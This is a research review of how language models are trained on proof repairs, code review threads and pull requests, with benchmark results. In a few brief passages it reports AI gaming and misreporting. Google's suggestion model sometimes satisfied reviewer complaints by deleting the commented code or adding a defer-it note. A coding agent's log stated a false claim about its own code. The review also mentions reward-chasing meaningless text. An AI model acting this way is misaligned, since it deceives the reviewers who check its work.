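| Wrong theorem | Replace one theorem that the proof uses with a related one | 154,870 |
| Wrong tactic | Replace one to three tactics with others of a similar type | 62,150 |
| Wrong ending | Hide up to half of the proof and have a language model complete it | 24,786 |
| Wrong line | Hide one line and have a language model fill it in | 18,319 |

Each example includes the correct proof, Lean's error message, the goal at the point of failure, and a language model's explanation of the error. The researchers know where the mistake is because they introduced it. Lean's message may not show the location, since a wrong theorem can cause an error much further down the proof.

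Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on these examples and tested them on 1,835 failed proofs of theorems that were not in the training data. Each model had one try at each proof.

| Model | Before training | Trained to repair and explain | Trained only to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.1% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion | 11.1% | 31.9% | 36.9% |
| Goedel-Prover, 8 billion | 15.5% | 34.6% | 36.7% |

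A 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover model without this training repaired 26.8% of proofs, though it is normally given many attempts. Learning to explain errors lowered the repair rates, but the explanations helped another model, DeepSeek, which repaired 29% of proofs with explanations from the trained Qwen and 4% with explanations from the untrained one.

These results show that models can learn a lot from failed proofs paired with error messages. They are much weaker evidence about human failures, because the test proofs contain the same four kinds of damage as the training proofs. Wang and colleagues think the large share of wrong-theorem errors reflects real proof development, but that share depends on how many swaps they tried and how many Lean rejected. Every theorem in APRIL is true and has a working proof close to the failed one, so the dataset has no examples of the repair that Ringer's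 Coq users made most often, changing something outside the proof.

Wang and colleagues tried asking a language model to add an "interesting" error, but they abandoned this method because the model kept making the same few superficial changes. They also had a stronger prover try to repair proofs that a small prover had got wrong by itself. The stronger prover usually started again from scratch, so they could not use the results as corrections and abandoned this method too. Failures that arise naturally may often have no nearby repair. If so, a dataset of near misses leaves out much of what goes wrong.

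### Repairing steps during a search

In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested the APRIL-trained Qwen model on errors that arose during proof search, rather than planted ones. Their prover builds a proof step by step. At each step, a small older model proposes up to eight tactics and Lean checks them. The prover normally discards the rejected tactics, but Deng and colleagues gave each one to the Qwen model to repair, with Lean's error message. They ran the system on 1,990 theorems, with a limit of ten minutes per theorem.

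| Tactics proposed at each point | Solved without repair | Solved with one repair per tactic | Average time without repair | Average time with one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 9.0% | 30 s | 30 s |
| 3 | 20.9% | 23.8% | 55 s | 84 s |
| 5 | 29.9% | 33.5% | 116 s | 192 s |
| 8 | 34.8% | 38.7% | 201 s | 367 s |

Repairs after the first added little. The largest gain was 82 theorems, with five proposals and up to three repairs of each, and 71 of those came from the first repair.

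It is less clear that repair is the best use of the time. Eight proposals without repair solved slightly more theorems than five with repair, in about the same average time. Deng and colleagues argue that these averages are misleading because theorems that reach the time limit inflate them. When they gave every theorem the same amount of time, adding a repair helped at nearly every limit. With eight proposals and ten minutes, the gain was 2.8 percentage points. They did not try more than eight proposals, the natural alternative to adding a repair.

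The repair rate for single steps is more informative about APRIL. In the run with eight proposals, Lean rejected 89,634 tactics, and the model turned only 6.2% of them into steps that Lean accepted. The same model had repaired 31.2% of APRIL's own test proofs. Its repair rate was highest for tactics that had made no progress, at 14.6%, and only 1.8% for type mismatches, where a step supplies the wrong kind of object. The low rate for type mismatches is surprising because most of APRIL's failures come from using theorems that almost fit, a common cause of such mismatches.

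The two rates are not directly comparable. APRIL's failed proofs all have a known repair, while many of the rejected tactics were probably hopeless. The model had also learned to correct whole proofs rather than single steps. Still, the drop suggests that skill at repairing manufactured errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when a model produces both kinds.

On a second set of 89 competition-style problems, allowing up to two repairs raised the number solved from 17 to 28. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because the problems are from Lean Workbook, the source of nearly a quarter of APRIL's correct proofs.

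Repeated attempts had a similarly limited effect in Isabelle. *CAPRI* (2026) compares five ways of using a language model to repair proofs, with 36 runs of each across 12 tasks. The two methods that made a single request per run succeeded in 22 and 24 runs, and the three that could retry succeeded in 29 to 32. But every method repaired 10 or 11 tasks at least once, so retrying mostly made success more consistent.

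### Proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write their proofs in ordinary language, so there is no exact verdict on whether the proofs are correct, but their revisions are easier to find. The preprint archive arXiv keeps successive versions of each paper, and when authors withdraw a paper, the earlier versions generally remain available with a short comment. A comment such as "the proof of Lemma 4 has a gap" would be a valuable label because the person who knows the argument best has located the fault.

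Most changes between versions would be harder to use because many of them, as in other documents, do not correct an error. Authors may also withdraw a paper for reasons unrelated to its mathematics. If an error is fatal, there is no corrected version to pair with the failed one.

A developer also cannot assume that unchanged passages are right. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an AI checker that found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints they tested, which presented solutions to important mathematical problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results still held after correction. In another paper, on a long-standing conjecture in number theory, the checker found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

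Nie and colleagues trained a version of their checker on graded attempts at competition problems instead of revision histories. One of their sources, the Open Proof Corpus, consists of proofs by language models. Each grade applies to a whole proof, so the researchers had to derive labels for individual errors. One model reads the proof in progressively smaller parts and lists possible errors. If the proof is valid, every listed error counts as a false alarm. If it is invalid, a second model judges each error five times with access to the reference answer. The researchers label an error serious if the model judges it so at least three times, and discard it otherwise.

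This produces labels for particular errors, but only a model has confirmed the serious ones. An author's comment on a withdrawn paper could confirm an error with more authority. The checker also has to separate serious errors from minor slips, because comparing two versions cannot show which is which.

The table shows how many invalid proofs the checker rejected when it could wrongly reject at most 5% of valid ones. All three methods used the open model gpt-oss-120b.

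| Test set | 16 votes on the whole proof | Checking listed errors | Checking listed errors, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Olympiad solutions from Pandit and colleagues | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Research-level problems | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Looking for specific errors helped on all three sets. Training added a lot only on the Putnam problems, the set closest to the training data. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cut-off using the test proofs themselves, so the checker might wrongly reject more than 5% of valid proofs on new material.

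## What do code review threads say about the code?

Code review produces comments like those on withdrawn proofs, but many more of them. Before a change enters a shared code base, a colleague reads it and attaches comments to particular lines. Google's reviewers write millions of these comments a year, according to *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024).

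The example is a line of C++ that stores the value "false" at a memory address. If the address is null, meaning it points nowhere, the program usually crashes.

| Step | What happens | What it could supply for training |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | A programmer submits code containing `*is_sloppy_function_name = false;` | A version to judge |
| Comment | A reviewer attaches a comment to that line, asking for a null check before the assignment | A place and a complaint |
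| Revision | The author puts the line inside `if (is_sloppy_function_name != nullptr)` | A correction |
| Reply | The author answers "Done." and marks the comment as resolved | A link between the complaint and the correction |
| Approval | Once satisfied, the reviewer writes "LGTM" (looks good to me) | A judgement of the whole change |

A review thread like this is closer to a step label than a comparison of two versions is. The reviewer marks the place in the code before anyone changes it, and the author's reply shows which complaint the edit answers. Readers often have to work out the reason themselves, as they do here.

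Even so, the comment doesn't show that the line was wrong. The reviewer was asking for a defensive habit, and if the rest of the program never passes a null address, the old line always worked.

### From threads to training data

Much of the research on review comments uses CodeReviewer, a dataset and model that Li, Duan and colleagues introduced in *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022). They collected pull requests from popular GitHub projects in nine programming languages. Their pretraining data has 6.8 million code changes, 2.5 million of them with comments. They also built three smaller datasets, each of which depends on an assumption about what reviewers and code authors meant.

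| Task | Training examples | Assumption | Result for their model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a change needs a comment | 266,000 | A change without comments is correct | Right 73.9% of the time (chance is 50%) |
| Write the comment | 118,000 | The first comment on a passage is the one to imitate | BLEU of 5.3 out of 100 |
| Revise the code, given the comment | 150,000 | If a later commit changes the same lines, the comment helped cause the change | Identical to the real revision 30.3% of the time |

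Programmers don't always respond to a review comment in their next edit, and *Distilling Desired Comments for Enhanced Code Review with Large Language Models* (2024) gives apparent examples from the CodeReviewer dataset. The dataset also excludes every case in which several comments led to one revision or one comment led to several, so it leaves out the more complicated threads.

### What reviewers comment on

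Many review comments are unclear or contain no request for a specific change. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) read 270 comments from CodeReviewer's training data for *Too Noisy To Learn* and classed 98 of them (36%) as noisy for one of these reasons. One example was "Why do we have this flag?"

Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, got a higher figure, judging 184 of 383 comments (48%) unsuitable for training a model that sees only the changed code.

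| Problem | Comments |
|---|---|
| Depends on information outside the displayed code | 61 |
| Asks a question without suggesting a change | 56 |
| Makes a remark or conversation | 42 |
| Is unclear, or the reviewer is unsure whether there is a problem | 25 |

The first row accounts for most of the difference between the two studies. Without it, the share falls to 32%, close to Liu and colleagues' 36%. Those 61 comments may be good reviews, but a model trained to write them from the displayed lines alone learns to guess. In 14 of them, the reviewer meant code elsewhere in the file, so the comment's position doesn't show where the problem is.

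The subject of a comment matters as much as its clarity. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026), in *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, had a Llama model classify all 176,613 comments in the dataset, and its classifications agreed well with human ones on a sample of 100. About 63% of the comments recommended a specific action, 25% asked for or gave clarification, and 13% only described something. But 80% concerned refactoring, which means restructuring code, and only 19% concerned bugs. (A comment could have more than one subject.)

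Even when a reviewer makes a clear request and the author carries it out, the old code was usually not wrong. Most of these revisions, like clarity edits in documents, are therefore better suited to preference pairs than to error labels.

### Cleaning up the comments

Liu and colleagues tested whether removing noisy comments from the training data produces a better model. They used GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 to filter the data, then trained the CodeReviewer model on what was left. For comparison, they also trained it on random samples of the same sizes. The table shows how closely the trained models' comments matched human comments that the researchers had judged valid.

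| Training data | Comments | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 6.17 |
| Kept by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 6.63 |
| Random sample of the same size | 87,872 | 6.18 |
| Kept by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.97 |
| Random sample of the same size | 39,625 | 6.20 |

The stricter filter raised the score by 13% with a third of the data. A random third did about as well as the full dataset, so the other 78,000 comments added little on this measure.

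The researchers also rated the models' comments on 100 code changes without knowing which model wrote each comment. With the stricter filter, the average rating for informativeness rose from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and for relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. For one change, the human reviewer had asked for a different naming style. The original model produced a question about what the line was for, while the model trained on GPT-3.5's selection produced a request to rename the variable, with a suggested name.

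However, the ratings did not cover whether the comments were correct. GPT-3.5 had filtered the comments without seeing the code, so it could judge only how they were written. A model trained on its selection will make more specific requests, but those requests can still be mistaken. The filter also discarded 63% of the valid comments in the hand-labelled sample.

Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. When Centellas-Claros and colleagues added their list of problems to the filter's prompt, it made little difference. They tested only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, though, and current models may do better.

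Another option is to rewrite poor comments instead of deleting them. Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui removed 5,895 irrelevant comments, such as "This is gross", and had Llama rewrite 77,824 that were unclear, wordy or rude. They left the other 92,894 alone to preserve the variety of human writing. Models trained on the result were better at writing comments and revising code. But rewriting improves only the wording, so it can't supply a reason that the reviewer never gave.

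### Rewarding a useful comment

Supervised training penalises a model for phrasing a good comment differently from the human reviewer. *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation* (Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards that avoid this. One measures how similar the comment is in meaning to the human comment. For the other, a second model revises the code based on the comment, and the reward measures how close the result is to the author's real revision.

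In the null-check example, the comment "guard against a null pointer here" should score well under both the similarity reward and the revision reward. The two rewards differ more when the human comment was poor. If the reviewer had only asked what the line was for, equally unhelpful questions would score higher under the similarity reward, while a comment that led to the null check would still score higher under the revision reward.

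The researchers first fine-tuned CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, on human comments, then trained it further by reinforcement learning with

reward = score − λ × KL

where KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model might learn to write meaningless text that happens to score well. They tried two versions of the revision reward. One compared the text of the second model's revision with the real one, using a variant of BLEU for code. The other used the second model's loss, which is lower when the model finds the real revision easier to predict.

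| Reward | Median BLEU against the human comment |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 7.05 |
| Similar meaning to the human comment | 7.68 |
| Revision, measured by loss | 7.31 |
| Revision, measured by matching text | 8.67 |

The matching-text reward did best, even though the test measured resemblance to human comments, which should have favoured the similarity reward. The loss version did no better than the similarity reward, so how a developer measures the revision matters a lot. OpenAI's o3-mini, acting as judge, preferred the best model's comments in 70% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 25%. It agreed with a human on 76 of 100 pairs. The researchers did not have o3-mini judge the models trained with the other two rewards.

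A high revision reward is also fairly easy to get, because nobody runs the revised code and most revisions change only a few lines. In Li and colleagues' data, returning the submitted code unchanged scored 59 out of 100 on ordinary BLEU. This may be why the average matching-text reward was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning, which raised it to 0.84.

*Sphinx* (2026) describes a third kind of reward, in which a model turns the human review into a checklist and scores a new review by how many items it covers. Longer reviews tend to cover more items, so the method penalizes length.

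### Review histories at Google

Frömmgen and colleagues trained a model to make the edits that reviewers ask for. They first trained it on more than 3 billion examples of software work, about 60 million of them from code review. They then fine-tuned it on human comments about specific lines, paired with the edits that resolved them.

Code authors dispute or reject some review comments, so their replies are a useful filter for training data. Training only on comments whose sole reply was "Done." raised the model's recall, the share of all comments for which it confidently suggests the right edit, by more than 20%. This filter probably favours simple requests that nobody disputes.

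Google released the first version to half of its engineers and the second to all of them. In the second version, the reviewer sees the suggested edit before the author does and can reject it. The table shows the share of all human review comments that reached each stage.

| Stage | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes a confident suggestion | 34.3% | 49.0% |
| The reviewer lets it through | Not applicable | 33.1% |
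| The author opens it | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| The author applies it | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Google's earlier announcement, *Resolving code review comments with ML* (Frömmgen and Kharatyan, 2023), reported that code authors applied 40% to 50% of the suggested edits they opened. This rate is much higher than 4.9%, but it excludes comments with no suggestion and suggestions that nobody opened. Even a few percent is a lot of comments at Google's scale, and the company expected to save hundreds of thousands of engineer hours each year.

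Some of the model's mistaken suggestions would have removed the reviewer's complaint without fixing the problem. The model sometimes added a note to make the change later, or deleted the code the reviewer had commented on. Google now blocks both kinds of suggestion. When developers rewrite a suggestion instead of accepting it, their version goes into the training data, which creates a revision history that starts with a model's attempt.

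Google also automates some of the reviewing with AutoCommenter, a tool that flags violations of best-practice rules. Tens of thousands of Google developers were using it every day, according to *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices* (2024).

### Does silence mean approval?

In CodeReviewer's source data, changes without comments outnumber those with comments by two or three to one. If the absence of comments meant approval, uncommented changes would be the largest source of labels in code review. Li and colleagues make this assumption in their first dataset.

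Reviewers may also be silent because they skimmed the code, already raised the same problem elsewhere, or left it to an automated tool. Google's second version has a similar ambiguity. If a reviewer ignores a suggested edit, the author still sees it marked as "Reviewed", although Frömmgen and colleagues note that reviewers are often in a hurry.

Treating silence as approval also affects how researchers judge a model. About 21% of the changes that Li and colleagues' model flagged had no human comment. The benchmark counts all of these as false alarms, but some may be problems the reviewer missed. Both rewards for comments have the same weakness, because a model's comment about a bug the humans overlooked would match neither the human comment nor the real revision.

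Comparing the code before and after review gives a partial check on what the comments say about it. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) chose 100 pull requests that each had exactly two commits, with human comments in between. They gave GPT-5.5 the original request and both versions of the code, but not the comments, and asked what a reviewer might have said about the first version. On average, the model recovered 81% of the 126 human comments, and every comment it wrote matched one of them.

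In these simple histories, code authors seem to have made few changes beyond those requested. A developer could use the same method to add missing reasons to other histories, much as Schick and colleagues did for Wikipedia edits. But the method can find only problems that somebody fixed, because a fault that both the author and the reviewer missed appears in both versions.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much AI reviewers miss. They collected 339 programs that coding agents had written for tasks with a known solution. A model compared each program with the solution and wrote 882 comments in total about possible problems. AI reviewers that saw the code, but not the solution, raised only 23% of these points on average. A developer who treated the absence of a comment as approval would have given a positive label to more than three-quarters of the possible problems. Some of these may not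 be real defects, since a program can differ from the known solution and still be correct.

The reviewers did somewhat better when they could see how the agent had worked. The full log of its messages, commands and test results raised the share to 26%, and an organised map of the log raised it to 30%. In one log, an agent wrote that its new function would still apply users' custom settings. This gave the reviewer a specific claim to test, and it turned out to be false.

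These figures don't show how often human reviewers miss defects. Measuring that would require a different test, such as planting known faults in code before review or tracing later bug fixes back to lines that reviewers passed without comment. Unless a developer knows that rate for the project, it is safer to leave lines that drew no review comments unlabelled than to mark them as correct.

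## Do models improve when trained on commits and pull requests?

Besides review comments, a pull request contains the original problem, the code before the change and the commits that changed it. Several research groups have trained models on millions of pull requests, usually during mid-training. The models got better at fixing real software, but how much they improved depended heavily on the fine-tuning that followed.

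### Rebuilding a pull request as a training sequence

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) gives one of the fullest descriptions of the process. In one example, Waitress, a Python web server, stripped certain characters from HTTP header values, although the HTTP standard allows them. A programmer fixed the bug by deleting one line.

| Part of the sequence | Content in this example | Who or what supplied it |
|---|---|---|
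| Issue | A report that the server should not strip these characters | A person |
| Pull request | The programmer's title and description of the fix | A person |
| Relevant files | The file `task.py` as it was before the change | A script, which looked up the files that the commits changed |
| Summary | An explanation of why the `strip()` call was a mistake | A language model, Qwen3 |
| Commit message | "Remove the strip() call from header value processing" and the function's name | A person, usually with rewriting by Qwen3 |
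| Edit | Find `value = value.strip()` and delete it | A person, with reformatting by a script |

If a pull request has several commits, each message and its edits follow in the order the programmer made them. The team used this layout for 6 million Python pull requests. A second set of 4 million, in many languages, also includes comments and reviews. The two sets overlap slightly and total 68.6 billion tokens. The team kept only pull requests that the projects had merged, and left out those made by bots.

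GitHub doesn't record which files the programmer opened, which tests failed along the way, or what the programmer was thinking between commits, so model developers have to invent some of this. In *daVinci-Dev*, the summary stands in for the programmer's planning, and Qwen3 replaces uninformative commit messages such as "fix" with fuller ones. Qwen3 is given the finished change, so it explains the work in hindsight, much like the model that Schick and colleagues used to explain Wikipedia edits.

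The list of relevant files is also unrealistic, because it contains only files that needed changing. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way learned to edit every file it was shown. They therefore had a Llama model suggest related files that the programmer had not changed, and added those to the sequence.

For part of the data in *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated each commit message as an AI agent's reasoning and each edit as its next action. They also made the simulated agent first open some wrong files, which the programmer may never have opened, and then write "I realize that I do not need to modify this file".

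Other formats keep less of the history. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges all the commits in a pull request into one set of edits. A script applies these edits to the old code and discards the example unless the result matches the new code exactly. This check guarantees a correct record of the overall change, but merging the commits removes anything the programmer tried and then undid.

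### Results on real software issues

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues that a model has to resolve by changing the code so that the project's tests pass. All of them excluded the benchmark's repositories from their pull request data. Most of the models are much weaker than the leading ones; GPT-5 had already scored 74.9% in 2025, according to Yang and colleagues' comparison.

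The table shows the percentage of issues solved with and without mid-training on human-made software data. Its NVIDIA results come from *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, October 2026). An agent trace is the log of a language model working on a task with tools, such as a file editor and a test runner.

| Study | Base model | Fine-tuning afterwards | Without | With | Change |
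|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 75,082 examples of finding and fixing bugs | 17.6 | 30.6 | +13.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B | 491 agent traces | 19.5 | 24.7 | +5.2 |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5, 32B | Weak (0.11 billion tokens of agent traces) | 34.8 | 39.5 | +4.7 |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5, 72B | Weak | 38.0 | 46.4 | +8.4 |
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5, 32B | Strong (0.7 billion tokens of agent traces) | 53.0 | 54.1 | +1.1 |
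| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5, 72B | Strong | 56.6 | 58.2 | +1.6 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 33 billion tokens, mostly agent traces | 57.1 | 56.1 | −1.0 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 30B | 100 billion tokens, mostly agent traces | 59.7 | 60.5 | +0.8 |

Training on pull requests helped a lot when the model would otherwise have scored poorly, but very little when fine-tuning had already brought it above 50%. Higher scores were still possible on the benchmark, since the score after full fine-tuning rose to 63.5% when Singhal and colleagues made agent traces 10% of the mid-training data.

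Yang and colleagues' results are harder to place in the table because their mid-training data mixes human and synthetic material. They used about 70 billion tokens from pull requests and 20 billion synthetic tokens repeated four times, so more than half of the training tokens were synthetic. The model's score rose as they increased the total from 50 to 150 billion tokens, but this doesn't show which part of the data helped.

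A rough comparison suggests that the synthetic part of the training data was not essential. After similar weak fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues' mid-trained model, Kimi-Dev, solved about 46.0% of the issues, a figure *daVinci-Dev* took from a chart. The 72B model in *daVinci-Dev* solved 46.4% with pull requests alone and less than half as many tokens. Kimi-Dev's best-known score, 60.4%, is not comparable because it came after reinforcement learning and from choosing among 40 candidate patches per issue.

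### Why NVIDIA found almost no gain

At first sight, *daVinci-Dev* and NVIDIA disagree about whether pull requests are worth training on. Three differences between the experiments could explain this.

The best-supported explanation is the amount of fine-tuning. In *daVinci-Dev*, moving from weak to strong fine-tuning cut the 72B model's gain from 8.4 points to 1.6. Even the strong version used only about 3.5 billion tokens, counting five passes through the data. NVIDIA's shorter fine-tuning run used more than nine times as many, and its full run nearly thirty times as many. Agent traces also show models finding and editing files, so a model trained on enough of them probably has less to learn from pull requests.

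The base models also differ. Qwen2.5 is a general model from 2024. NVIDIA's is newer, and after fine-tuning it scored higher than the best *daVinci-Dev* model even without the extra mid-training. It may already have known much of what it could learn from the pull requests.

The format of the data might matter too. The Python sequences in *daVinci-Dev* follow the order of an agent's work, from reading the issue to opening files to editing them. NVIDIA kept its human data closer to its original form. Zhu and colleagues tested two other choices of format on their Python data and found that both made a difference:

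| Pull request data | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Edits as text to find and replace, with the linked issue | 27.8% |
| Edits as text to find and replace, without the linked issue | 25.7% |
| Edits as ordinary Git differences, with the linked issue | 24.4% |

However, format doesn't explain the disagreement well. When *daVinci-Dev* used only the Python pull requests, which have the most agent-like format, the 72B model scored 56.5% after strong fine-tuning, compared with 56.6% without them. The 32B model didn't improve either. The small gains in the table appeared only when *daVinci-Dev* added the pull requests in other languages, whose format is less agent-like. So with strong fine-tuning, the Python-only experiment gave much the same result as NVIDIA's.

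Neither result is precise. A gain of 1.6 points is eight issues out of 500, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points between their training runs could be noise.

### Which comparisons isolate the human data

Zhu and colleagues provide the cleanest test. Their model trained on pull requests scored 13.0 points higher than the same base model given the same fine-tuning but no pull requests, which scored 17.6%. They emphasise a 12.3-point gain over Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which scored slightly above 17.6%, but that model also had different fine-tuning, so the comparison mixes two changes.

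They also trained a model on about the same number of tokens of GitHub data in an older style, with ordinary Git diffs, configuration files and no linked issues. It scored only 20.4%, so most of the gain depended on how they selected and presented the pull requests.

The *daVinci-Dev* comparisons also change only the mid-training data, but Qwen3 wrote part of every sequence. NVIDIA's comparison doesn't isolate pull requests. In its full mixture, issues and pull requests make up 41% of the tokens and other commit data 3%. The rest includes whole repositories, system logs, agent traces and repeated pretraining data. The version without agent traces still contains all the other sources, so the 0.8-point gain doesn't measure what pull requests contribute.

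These results don't settle the more important question of whether the revisions themselves help. The main experiments don't compare pull requests with the same amount of finished code, or commits in order with the same commits merged into one change. Ross and colleagues compared student traces with equal amounts of finished programs, but they used much smaller models. Zhu and colleagues got the largest gain in the table from merged changes, so a model can learn a lot from the code before and after a request without seeing the versions in between.

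### Rewarding similarity to the human patch

Wei and colleagues, at Meta, used pull requests for reinforcement learning instead. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model an issue and the contents of the relevant files, and had it reason about the problem and write a patch. The reward was

reward = −1 if the patch has the wrong format, and otherwise its similarity to the human patch, from 0 to 1

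A standard Python function measures how similar the two patches are as text. This doesn't require running the code, so the researchers could use projects whose tests are hard to set up. They trained the model with GRPO, which here compares the rewards of 16 answers to each issue.

The drawback is that a correct patch gets a low reward if it differs from the human one. In the Waitress example, the programmer deleted the call to `strip()`. Changing the call to strip only spaces and tabs would probably fix the bug too, but would match the human patch less closely. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage a model from exploring other solutions. They also tried rewarding only exact matches, but the model almost never produced one and improved less.

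Given the files to change and one attempt per issue, the original Llama model fixed 5.4% of the SWE-bench Verified issues and the reinforcement-trained model fixed 34.8%. Much of this gain came from learning the required format, which the original model got right only 12% of the time. A model fine-tuned on general data and synthetic solutions based on the same pull requests is a better comparison, because it used the correct format slightly more often than the reinforcement-trained model. It fixed 29.6% of the issues. The full system reached 41.0% by generating 500 patches per issue and using tests to choose among them.

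The researchers also reported gains on tasks unlike the ones in training:

| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Predicting what a program outputs | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, strict answer format | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

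The gain in mathematics is 10.5 points, but only 2.8 when answers in another common format also count. The gain in general knowledge is only 0.3 points. Outside software, reinforcement learning on pull requests clearly did no harm, but the evidence that it helped is modest. It is also unclear whether the content of the pull requests mattered, since the researchers did not compare this model with one trained to reason on a different kind of problem.

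Mid-training produced similar results in *daVinci-Dev*, where models trained on Python pull requests and agent traces gained 0.4 to 2.1 points on three science benchmarks.

Wei and colleagues' method is a form of outcome supervision, because neither the model's reasoning nor the programmer's intermediate commits affect the reward directly.

### Chains of pull requests

One pull request often continues or repairs an earlier one, so a series of them can record a longer piece of work. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes how to build training tasks from chains of up to five pull requests in nine large projects, using programmers' references to earlier requests.

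A language model turns each pull request into a task without revealing the solution. Another model, GLM-4.6, then works through the chain of tasks and carries its own code from one to the next, so an early mistake can affect later tasks. GLM-4.6 also compares each result with the human patch and gives feedback for up to three rounds of corrections. The researchers keep only attempts that score at least 0.8 out of 1.

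This produced 239 training examples, averaging 116 tool calls each. Fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 60.8% to 63.2% and on Toolathlon, a test of using many software tools, from 15.7% to 23.1%. The training examples came from GLM-4.6 itself, so it was not copying a stronger model.

To test whether the links between pull requests mattered, the researchers also built chains from requests that were merely close together in time. A model trained on 600 of these chains scored 61.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on Toolathlon, almost as high as with the linked chains. Training on linked chains gave a higher average across six tests, but most of that difference came from one customer-service test.

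Training on 2,786 single pull requests lowered the score on SWE-bench Verified to 16.6%. A drop that large is hard to explain only by the lack of links between pull requests. The number of examples also differed, so the value of linking them is still uncertain. In all three datasets, people supplied the tasks and reference patches, but a model made the attempts, including any mistakes and corrections.

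### Predicting the next edit

A coding assistant can use edit histories more directly by predicting a programmer's next change. In *Next Edit Prediction*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the next version of a piece of code, given the original, the edits so far and the current version. For instance, after a programmer adds a setting to a function, the model might add the same setting where the program calls that function.

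The researchers started with GitHub commits in seven programming languages. They kept commits with at least two small, nearby edits and had GPT-4o mini remove those whose last edit did not follow from the earlier ones. This left 3,211 training examples. They tested models on 210 commits they picked by hand from popular projects.

| Model | Exactly the same next version | Programmer's edit present, possibly among others | Right place |
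|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32B, fine-tuned | 51.4% | 52.4% | 73.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.7% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 62.4% | 76.2% |

The fine-tuned model did best on exact matches. The larger models, given only one example of the task, more often included the right edit and found the right place to edit, but they sometimes made several edits at once, which rules out an exact match. Fine-tuning may have helped partly by training the smaller model to stop after one edit. Lu and colleagues do not report scores for the smaller models before fine-tuning, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

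The data also captures less of the editing process than the task suggests. Git doesn't record the order of edits within a commit and normally lists each file's edits from top to bottom, so the "next" edit may be lower in the file rather than later in time. The researchers also excluded commits that deleted anything, so the examples contain almost no corrections. Keystroke records like ScholaWrite's would fit this task better.

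### Where models learn to recover from failure

The evidence that models learn from human changes is strongest for finding and making edits. After mid-training on pull requests, Zhu and colleagues' model chose the right files 80.7% of the time, up from 74.3%, and the right lines 52.2% of the time, up from 46.6%. The share of its patches that a program could apply rose from 81.8% to 95.2%.

Singhal and colleagues tested commit data separately by giving models a file's full commit history and asking them to write out its final version. After 10 billion tokens of mid-training, a model got 1.3% of the files exactly right without commit data and 29.8% when commit data made up half of the mixture. A large gain is not surprising, since some of the training examples had the same form as the test, but it shows that a model can learn from human commits to track a long series of changes. Such scores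 did not reliably predict how well a model would fix issues after fine-tuning.

Merged pull requests contain much less about recovering from failure, because they usually omit test output and the mistakes a programmer corrected before committing. To fill this gap, the *daVinci-Dev* team had GLM-4.6 attempt real tasks and run the tests. About three-quarters of its 74,000 attempts ended with tests still failing, and the team used both these and the successful attempts in mid-training. Singhal and colleagues likewise added agent traces to teach models to test their changes and recover from failures, because their human data lacked such examples.

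In NVIDIA's experiment, most of the improvement came from the agent traces. The researchers tested the model in six agent programs, which give it tools and instructions in different ways. Its average score on SWE-bench Verified was 48.1% without mid-training, 49.9% with mid-training on the human data, and 59.8% when agent traces were added. Some of the gain from agent traces probably came from familiarity with the tools rather than better recovery.

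Yang and colleagues came closer to measuring recovery. They counted how many issues a model had solved after its first fix, before it reran any tests, and how many more it solved by the end. Over three runs of 500 issues, their full training recipe raised the number solved by the first fix from 484 to 605, but the number solved later rose only from 94 to 113. The recipe included synthetic data and reinforcement learning, so we can't credit even this small improvement in recovery to human histories.

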